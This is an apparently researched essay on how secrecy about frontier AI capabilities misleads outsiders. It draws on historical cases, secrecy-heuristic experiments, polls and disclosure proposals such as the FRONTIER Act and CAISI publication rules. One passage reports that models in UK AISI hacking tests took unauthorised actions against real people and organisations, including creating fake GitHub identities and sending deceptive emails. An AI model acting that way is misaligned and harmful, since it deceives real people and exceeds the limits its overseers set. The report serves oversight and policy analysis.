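Silence sometimes gives a secret away. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms can split without being struck by anything. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response. American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and the leading scientists in the field were no longer publishing. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

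He was right. American physicists had begun holding back their papers in 1940, at first by voluntary agreement. But Soviet spies in Britain had already told Stalin's government about bomb research there, and historians disagree about how much his letter mattered.

Flerov could interpret the lack of fission papers because he knew what to expect. Many had appeared in 1939, and physicists in other branches were still publishing. But he couldn't tell how far the Americans had got. They didn't achieve a chain reaction until that December, and a reader who assumed the bomb was nearly finished would have been wrong by about three years.

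### How much of this applies to AI

Leads as long as the codebreakers' would be enormous in AI. At a doubling time of four months, Cocks's lead of 3 years 4 months would be ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. The 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis would be 48 doublings, which is implausible. Such long leads are less likely in AI because a frontier model takes a vast number of chips as well as ideas, while Cocks could work out his method with pencil and paper. AI companies also earn their money by releasing models, usually within months, whereas GCHQ had nothing to sell.

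The precedent is more worrying for ideas that need little hardware. If training efficiency triples each year, an agency with 50,000 hidden chips would need methods about 2.7 years ahead to match a company with a million chips, and Cocks's lead was longer than that. But very few people outside governments studied encryption in 1973, so hardly anyone could have rediscovered his idea, whereas thousands of people now look for better ways to train models. To stay ahead, a secret team would also need to make a series of such discoveries without anyone outside finding them too.

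IBM's conduct over DES is probably a better guide to today's companies. IBM found something dangerous, talked to the NSA and kept quiet until outsiders found it too. AI companies publish more readily when the stakes are low. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened form of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. The attacks didn't affect any system in use. But the companies withheld the methods behind the December encryption warning, which concerned cryptography in use.

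An error as large as the missile gap seems unlikely for American models, because anyone can use a frontier model from a few months ago and estimate from it what newer ones can do. Outsiders could not test Soviet missiles this way. A secret project in a rival state is more like the missile gap. The suggestion that a Chinese military site hides an AI data centre, because a covert project would leave no public evidence, resembles the Air Force's argument in 1960, and satellite pictures are again the best way to check it.

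Flerov's method would be harder to use now. AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a missing paper is weak evidence of government secrecy. Gaps between model releases may be more useful. If a company that usually releases a model every two months went half a year without releasing one while still buying chips, outsiders would have good reason to ask what it was using the chips for.

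### Which secrets come out

Like the cases from 2026, these cases leave out secrets that are still being kept, so they can't give an average lead. Ellis writes that agencies normally allow disclosure only once secrecy has no further benefit, which would rule out disclosing any discovery that still helps GCHQ or the NSA read other people's messages. After Coppersmith's account appeared, Adi Shamir challenged him to say that IBM had found no stronger attack on DES since. Coppersmith didn't answer, according to the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. He may have been hiding a stronger attack, or he may not have been free to say that there was none.

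The record is probably also biased in the other direction, toward agencies' successes. An agency has reason to be proud of having invented RSA first, and much less reason to publish a history of the ideas it missed. Ellis mentions only one missed idea, in a short paragraph.

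## Experiments and surveys on how people judge secret capabilities

Outsiders misjudged the Soviet missile force and distrusted the NSA's curves, but secrecy was only one of several causes, and we can't isolate its effect from the historical record. Experimenters can come closer by giving two groups the same text and telling only one group that it was secret. No published experiment seems to measure how classified access to AI changes people's beliefs about AI. The nearest evidence is about foreign policy papers and an air crash.

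### The same document, marked secret

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) found that people tend to think better of information when they believe it was once secret. In the first of its three experiments, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The psychologists described the other two experiments in the New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*. In one, participants read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop one foreign country from selling fighter jets to another. The experimenters randomly labeled one paper as formerly classified and the other as always public. Most participants thought that whichever paper was labeled classified was more accurate and better reasoned.

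According to Richey (2013) in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, participants rated the quality of papers labeled secret at an average of 7.46 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.93 for papers labeled public. The difference is modest but statistically significant, and the papers' content can't explain it, because each paper was labeled secret for some participants and public for others.

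In the last experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who thought it had been secret rated it more useful and accurate, and thought the officials who relied on it had made a wiser decision. If this carries over to AI, the public would think better of a decision to delay a model if officials cited a classified test than if they cited a public test with the same result.

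But these participants had read the documents. People who hear of a classified AI test usually know only that it took place, so the experiments don't measure what they would imagine the result to be.

Trusting secrets more may not be a mistake. Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on analysts' errors of judgment, asked in a comment on Richey's post what evidence there was that classified reports are less accurate than newspapers. Another commenter replied that the classified label may be a useful guide that fails when officials use it too freely. A secret test of an AI's hacking ability could well be more accurate than a public one, but the NSA would also classify the result of a badly designed test.

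Professional analysts may be less influenced by classification. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked intelligence analysts how likely pieces of information were to be accurate, given ratings of the source, ratings of the content and a classification level. Neither of their two experiments found a significant effect of classification, but the samples were small enough that the experiments could have missed an effect of half a point on an eleven-point scale. The analysts also had explicit reliability ratings, which the readers of the fighter-jet papers did not.

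People with clearances can also overvalue the secret information they see. A former military intelligence officer warns in TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015) against anyone who claims to know better only because their source is classified. The post draws on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An official who had read the results of the NSA's hacking test might dismiss what outsiders say about frontier AI, even in fields the test doesn't cover.

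### Black boxes on a page

In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) tested how blacked-out passages in government documents affect readers' beliefs. They used the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, but a persistent conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and the government covered it up.

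The first experiment, in 2014, had about 2,500 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read a short, balanced article on the two explanations. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. A second group read the same text with black boxes added over blank space, which made passages seem to be missing. A control group read old recipes instead. Participants then rated five statements about the crash, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 6, where a higher score meant stronger belief in the conspiracy.

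The researchers repeated the experiment in 2015 with about 2,500 new people. This time they told the group with black boxes that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. The table gives each group's average score, followed by the share of people who scored above the midpoint of the scale.

| Group | 2014, no reason given | 2015, reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
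| Recipes only | 2.60 (26%) | 2.64 (29%) |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 (24%) | 2.50 (24%) |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 (18%) | 2.35 (20%) |

The documents made people less inclined to believe the conspiracy, and the boxes cancelled about 70% of that effect in the first experiment and half of it in the second. Giving a reason may have helped a little, but the experiments took place 16 months apart with different participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

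The researchers expected the boxes to have the most effect on people who already tended to believe in conspiracies, but neither experiment supported this. Even fairly trusting readers became more suspicious.

Blacked-out passages did not leave people more suspicious than reading no documents in either experiment. On this evidence, an agency worried about feeding rumours has little reason to prefer silence to a partly redacted report. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up is a close parallel, because readers could see the main conclusions but not most of the evidence. The blacked-out pages about the White House framework are a poor parallel, because they contained hardly anything that could have reassured a reader.

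The participants weren't representative of Americans, and the redaction boxes hid nothing. Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to have a stronger effect. They also measured belief in a cover-up, not beliefs about how good a hidden technology is. Someone could suspect officials of hiding a bad AI policy without thinking the officials have a better model.

These results seem to conflict with the laboratory game of Jin, Luca and Martin, whose players weren't suspicious enough of silence. But silence in that game did suggest a bad result, while the black boxes revealed nothing about why the plane exploded. People may react too little to silence when it is informative and too much when it isn't. That would be a problem for judging secret AI capabilities, because outsiders often don't know why an agency is silent.

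### Reasons for secrecy, and officials without names

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes an experiment that varied a government's stated reason for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked the secrecy, but they minded it less when the reason was to protect sensitive information or make an agreement more likely, and more when the reason was to avoid criticism at home.

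The administration's reasons for withholding its AI framework included national security and protecting the government's internal deliberations. The first resembles the reason that respondents accepted most easily, while the second could look more like avoiding criticism. However, the experiment measured whether people found secrecy acceptable, not what they thought was behind it.

Much of what the public hears about classified AI comes from unnamed officials. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studies this kind of partial secrecy through two survey experiments about military action, using nationally representative samples. It argues that statements from unnamed officials can raise support for the use of force because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. A reader who learns from an unnamed official that the NSA is testing a powerful model might similarly assume that the agency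 has it under control. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect extends to technology.

Claims that someone is suppressing information can also divide people by politics. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, reports on research by Victoria Parker and colleagues into claims of censorship on subjects such as vaccine risks. Earlier work had suggested that people value restricted information more, but Parker's team found that the reaction depended on ideology.

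AI may not provoke such a split yet. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October 2026, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and people in both parties worried about how fast it was developing. If AI secrecy became a partisan issue, news of the same classified test could push Democrats and Republicans towards opposite conclusions.

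### What the polls ask

Recent polls measure worry and trust much better than they measure beliefs about capability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

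Neither result shows whether people overestimate or underestimate current AI. Someone could think today's models are weak and still fear what comes next, or know exactly how good they are and think the pace of development is about right.

Most people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. The government also did poorly on a related question, with 67% of adults in the October poll disapproving of Trump's handling of AI.

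These questions don't measure whether people believe what companies or officials say about AI's capabilities. Neither does YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), which covers trustworthiness "in general". A person might distrust AI executives because of job losses or the executives' politics and still believe the benchmark scores their companies report.

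Low trust could still affect how people interpret news of a restricted model. They may think a company is boasting if it calls its hidden model powerful, or covering something up if it calls the model safe. Publishing more would then change fewer minds than it should, at least when the company is the only source. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

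No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared test results with what the public, members of Congress or their staff believe current models can do. Budd's and Khanna's letters are a poor substitute because they show what the two members had read, but not how capable they thought the best models were.

### Misjudging the AI that people can use

If people are badly wrong about models they use every day, secrecy is a smaller part of the problem than it seems. The best evidence comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. Afterwards the programmers believed the tools had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tools had increased it by about 19%.

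So the participants thought a task took 0.80 times as long with AI when it actually took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. By the earlier formula, ignoring a one-month government lead gives an error of a factor of 1.2 if ability doubles every four months. This comparison is rough because the first error is in working time and the second is in a model's ability. The tools have also improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how useful they are now. Still, the participants were skilled, and they misjudged work they had just done themselves.

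People also underestimate AI capabilities. In July 2026, many Fable 5 users mistakenly took rerouting by its safeguards as a sign that the model itself was weaker.

Outdated knowledge of public models can multiply the error that secrecy causes. Suppose the best public model can do a ten-hour task, and the government's one-month lead lets its model do a task of about twelve hours. Someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago and thinks the limit is one hour underestimates the government's model by a factor of about 12. Secrecy accounts for a factor of only 1.2, so trying the current public model would correct most of the mistake. A researcher who uses the best public model every day makes only the smaller error, so secrecy accounts for a larger share of the error among well-informed people.

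This reasoning doesn't extend to hacking, where Fable's safeguards hide the underlying model's skill even from attentive customers.

An experimenter could test fairly cheaply how classified access affects people's guesses about AI capabilities. One group would learn the public model GPT-5.5's score on ExploitBench. A second group would also learn that officials were testing a restricted model whose score was classified. Both groups would then guess the best model's score. CAISI has since published Mythos Preview's score, so the experimenter could check which group was closer, as long as no participant already knew it.

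### "It's a big deal"

Public arguments about AI risk often depend on knowledge that only one side has. Some insiders say they have learned something alarming that they can't describe. In December 2026 the chief executive of Cloudflare confirmed a private briefing on the encryption findings and called the matter a big deal, but didn't say what it was.

A listener can't check such a statement but needn't ignore it. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the discovery is serious. Suppose too that a briefed executive would call it a big deal 90% of the time if it were serious and 30% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because the briefers exaggerated or because the company sells security products. The chance that it is serious then rises to

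0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

That is a big change, but it still leaves the listener thinking that the discovery is probably not serious.

Sceptics tend to treat unpublished abilities as a kind of marketing. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 7 June 2026), the technology writer Om Malik argued that Anthropic had picked a name that means a story people "receive rather than verify". In his view, the name encourages people to accept the company's account without asking for a safety evaluation or a benchmark.

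Malik had some reason for suspicion, since only a small group could use Mythos when he wrote. But outsiders didn't have to rely on Anthropic alone, because UK AISI had published its own results in April. Fable 5 went on sale two days after Malik's post. A sceptic who tested its hacking ability then would mostly have got the older fallback model, and could have sincerely concluded that the stories about Mythos were hype.

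In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed holding Mythos back for four months among the company's safety decisions, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Public dates account for only about two of those months, from April to June. He may have been counting from February, before the public had heard of the model, or up to some later release. If he was counting from February, Anthropic's lead over the public was twice as long as outsiders could have worked out from the announcements.

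Some people treat a lack of evidence as proof of a secret project. The clearest documented example concerns China rather than Mythos. The article about a Chinese military site explained away the lack of evidence for a covert AGI programme there. If both evidence and its absence count in favour of a hidden project, nothing outsiders could observe would count against it.

Such beliefs become harder to change when a secret comes out. Anyone who had believed November's rumour that Anthropic had broken RSA could feel vindicated by the companies' December statement, though it didn't list RSA among the affected methods.

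## Proposals for telling outsiders more

Governments classify test results and withhold their rules, while companies keep their best models and scores private. Most proposals address either government secrecy or company secrecy and would do little about the other. For instance, a law that makes a developer publish its risk assessments has no effect on a classified NSA test of the same model.

### Outside assessors for the NSA's test

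In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to the scheme under Executive Order 14409. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres to assess how the government evaluates frontier models, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The candidate centres include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and work for the agencies involved, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision on each model. Liu, who wrote the plan, accepts that an extra step takes time and money but considers both manageable.

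These centres could catch mistakes in a test that nobody outside government can now check. But the Pentagon pays them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. Their findings would presumably be classified, like the test itself, so the public would know that competent people had checked the test but not how any model did on it.

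The criteria for partners would be public, so a hospital could work out whether it qualified for early access and complain if officials turned it down without a good reason. But the plan would not make companies less secretive about their models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a similar centre that would develop benchmarks for the Commerce Department and compete with industry for staff. This centre could probably publish more, since much of the department's AI testing is unclassified.

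### Letting CAISI publish again

The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked officials in June to lift the halt on CAISI's publications. CAISI has resumed reporting on Chinese models, but it had stopped reporting on American ones long before the halt. Lifting the halt might therefore change nothing, and requiring CAISI to publish would do more.

A rule could require CAISI to release its scores for each American model on the day the model goes on sale. Outsiders could then check the company's own claims and learn what the model can do without its filters. This would probably do little harm to security, since UK AISI already publishes similar scores. It could do more harm to companies' openness with CAISI, because a company that feared a bad public score might hand over its model later or leave the safeguards on.

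Two proposed laws would strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law and raise its funding from about $15 million to $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's current funding. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

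Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but the Secretary could still tell the director to keep results private. The White House's influence is also growing. CAISI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and in November the centre had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

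Private partners can publish some of the testing methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI. A benchmark like this may help outsiders test public models, but it doesn't show how an unreleased model scored.

### A public summary of a secret test

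Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. He wants them to use targeted restrictions and publish the rest.

UK AISI has already published something close to this. Nolan reports that during hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute described the behaviour, which included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. It also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Readers could use these details to judge how seriously to take the count, and an attacker would learn little from them.

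A public summary of a classified NSA test could look like this imaginary one:

> In March the NSA tested an unreleased American model, with safeguards off, on a simulated company network with basic defences. The model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The best model on public sale, also with safeguards off, completed it in 1 of 10. Across all tasks, the unreleased model succeeded half the time at work that takes a skilled person 12 hours, compared with 8 hours for the public model. The unreleased model failed every time against a network with a trained security team. The developer plans to release it publicly, with safeguards, within two months.

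The most useful fact here is the comparison with a model people can buy. If the length of hacking tasks doubles every four months, the unreleased model is ahead by

4 × log₂(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.3 months.

Someone who had assumed that the government had nothing better than the public would learn that the true figure was 1.5 times their estimate. Someone who had assumed a one-year lead would have expected the model to manage 64-hour tasks, more than five times the true length, and could also correct their estimate.

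The other details keep readers from making too much of the result. A model that succeeds in six of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The failures against a trained security team would reassure a bank more than a small firm. Both could use the release date to estimate roughly how long they had to prepare.

The summary leaves out several facts that the NSA would know.

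| Left out | Why it is risky to publish | What outsiders lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpatched flaws the model found | Attackers could use them at once | Very little about the model's general ability |
| How it got past each defence | Attackers would learn which defences fail | Detail that defenders need, which officials could send them privately |
| The testers' prompts and tools | Attackers could try them on other models | The means to repeat the test |
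| The test questions | Developers could train models on them | A way to judge how hard the test was |
| The NSA's pass mark | A developer could aim just below it | Whether the model counts as covered |
| The model's name | Thieves would know which company to target | A way to compare this score with later ones |

Whether to disclose the model's name is the hardest of these decisions. Officials could withhold it until the model goes on sale and then add it, so that researchers could run their own tests and compare results.

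Even this summary would tell a foreign government roughly what a new American model can do. Companies often advertise this themselves, so the added harm seems small for a model about to go on sale. The harm would be greater for a model that the NSA had retrained for spying, because a score would warn the targets about what it can do. Officials would then have good reason to refuse to release a summary, so outsiders would learn the least about systems that are already hard for them to see.

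Officials would also need to publish a summary of every test of a commercial model, not just the reassuring ones.

### Later release, and researchers with clearances

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts the NSA's role with government evaluations of drugs and vehicles, whose records courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review. Some secrets become harmless quickly, but American secrets of lasting historical value can normally stay classified for 25 years, which is too long to be useful for judging AI.

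A rule could instead require test scores to be published six months after the government gets a model. If the government had a model two months before the public, its scores would appear after four months of public use. That would be too late to correct beliefs about that model, but the scores would show how long the government's leads usually are. If a year of results showed leads of one to three months, an outsider who assumed two would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.2, given a four-month doubling time.

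The delay in publishing a model's scores should have a fixed end date. If it lasted until the model went on sale, officials could indefinitely withhold the scores of a model that was never sold. After the end date, they would still need to withhold information about any unpatched flaws.

Officials could also give a few independent researchers security clearances, show them the classified results and let them publish a verdict. METR reviews Anthropic in a similar way. These researchers could help members of Congress question what an agency tells them in classified briefings.

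Clearances can take many months, though, and reviewers could delay or cut whatever the researchers write. Most foreign experts would be unable to take part. An agency could also favour researchers it expected to agree with it, so an outside scientific body should probably choose the candidates. Disclosing results after a fixed delay and giving cleared researchers access would both reduce the state's secrecy, and the companies' too when a test covers an unreleased model.

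### The FRONTIER Act

Most of the pending bills are about companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI. The bill would require developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, including the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess their safety practices at least every six months. They would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of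 each assessment.

These assessments cover models that companies use only in-house, so the public could learn something about the most advanced internal models. Officials could challenge excessive redactions, which would partly fix a weakness of today's state laws. But a new danger could take up to seven months to appear in a published assessment, and if capability doubles every four months, models could be 3.4 times as capable by then. The bill also exempts the government's copies from the Freedom of Information Act.

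The bill does less about models that only the government has. As under California's law, giving a model to an agency for testing wouldn't count as deploying it. If a developer supplies a model for use under a confidentiality agreement made for security reasons, it could send its report to the Under Secretary and delay publication until it supplies the model to someone without such an agreement. The report on a model built only for the NSA might therefore never be published. The clause also seems to cover models supplied to trusted partners who sign such agreements.

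From January 2027, laws in New York and Illinois would make it harder to hide a model built only for the NSA. But the FRONTIER Act is meant to override them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In this one case, the Act could leave outsiders knowing less than if it didn't pass.

The bill would do more about secret delays. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons in writing and send each order to Congress. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. If the administration has secretly "rejected or pulled back several models", as VandeHei wrote, the bill would make doing so again harder. Officials could still privately ask a company to wait, or cite a different reason for a restriction.

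A stricter bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials would learn much more about the models, but unless the department published its results, the gap between what officials and the public know would widen.

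### What Anthropic proposed, and the bill it circulated

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that public risk reports should allow a reader to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who knew everything the developer knows. Developers would publish these reports at least every six months, covering every model they supply to others and any substantially riskier model they use in-house. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, and would then publish an opinion on the report and its redactions.

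This standard is close to a direct test of whether secrecy misleads people. But evaluators couldn't disclose national security matters, so it would work much better for a company's own secrets than for a government's.

Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which *Politico* published in October. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. This would inform officials quickly, but not the public.

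Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft bill, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer he cites, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". If that happened, their reports would be poor evidence of what a hidden model can do. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, although under the framework a federal law should do this only if it was at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise that part.

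### Publishing the best internal scores

A simpler rule would make each company publish every three months the highest score any of its models had reached on a few standard tests, whether or not the model was on sale. The company wouldn't have to name the model or explain how it worked. METR gave outsiders similar information in the autumn when it reported the score of Anthropic's unreleased Model 4.

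This proposal targets company secrecy, but the scores would also give outsiders a rough upper limit on what an agency can get by using a company's model. The limit would be least reliable for hacking, where an agency might gain most by training its copy further.

Publishing test scores would show rivals how far ahead a company was, which might push them to go faster. Companies could also train their models to do well on the chosen tests. CAISI could reduce that problem by keeping the tests private and publishing only the scores. The tests would have to be hard enough to show differences between the best models.

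### Objections from several directions

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects the White House's unpublished framework to become "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach, Nolan reports. He objects both to the secrecy and to what he sees as an emerging licensing system. Publishing the framework would address the secrecy, but officials could still decide who gets a model and when.

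AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing reduces competition and innovation, and that Anthropic dealt with the dangers of Mythos without a government order. This is a reasonable argument against making companies wait for permission, but a weaker one against making them publish, because another company that found such a danger in its own model might not disclose it.

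The administration's reasons for secrecy, mainly national security and companies' commercial secrets, support withholding attack methods and perhaps the NSA's pass mark. They are much less convincing for withholding the definition of a covered model. According to Nolan, even some companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit one for review. They could have learned this from a published definition, which wouldn't have helped an attacker.
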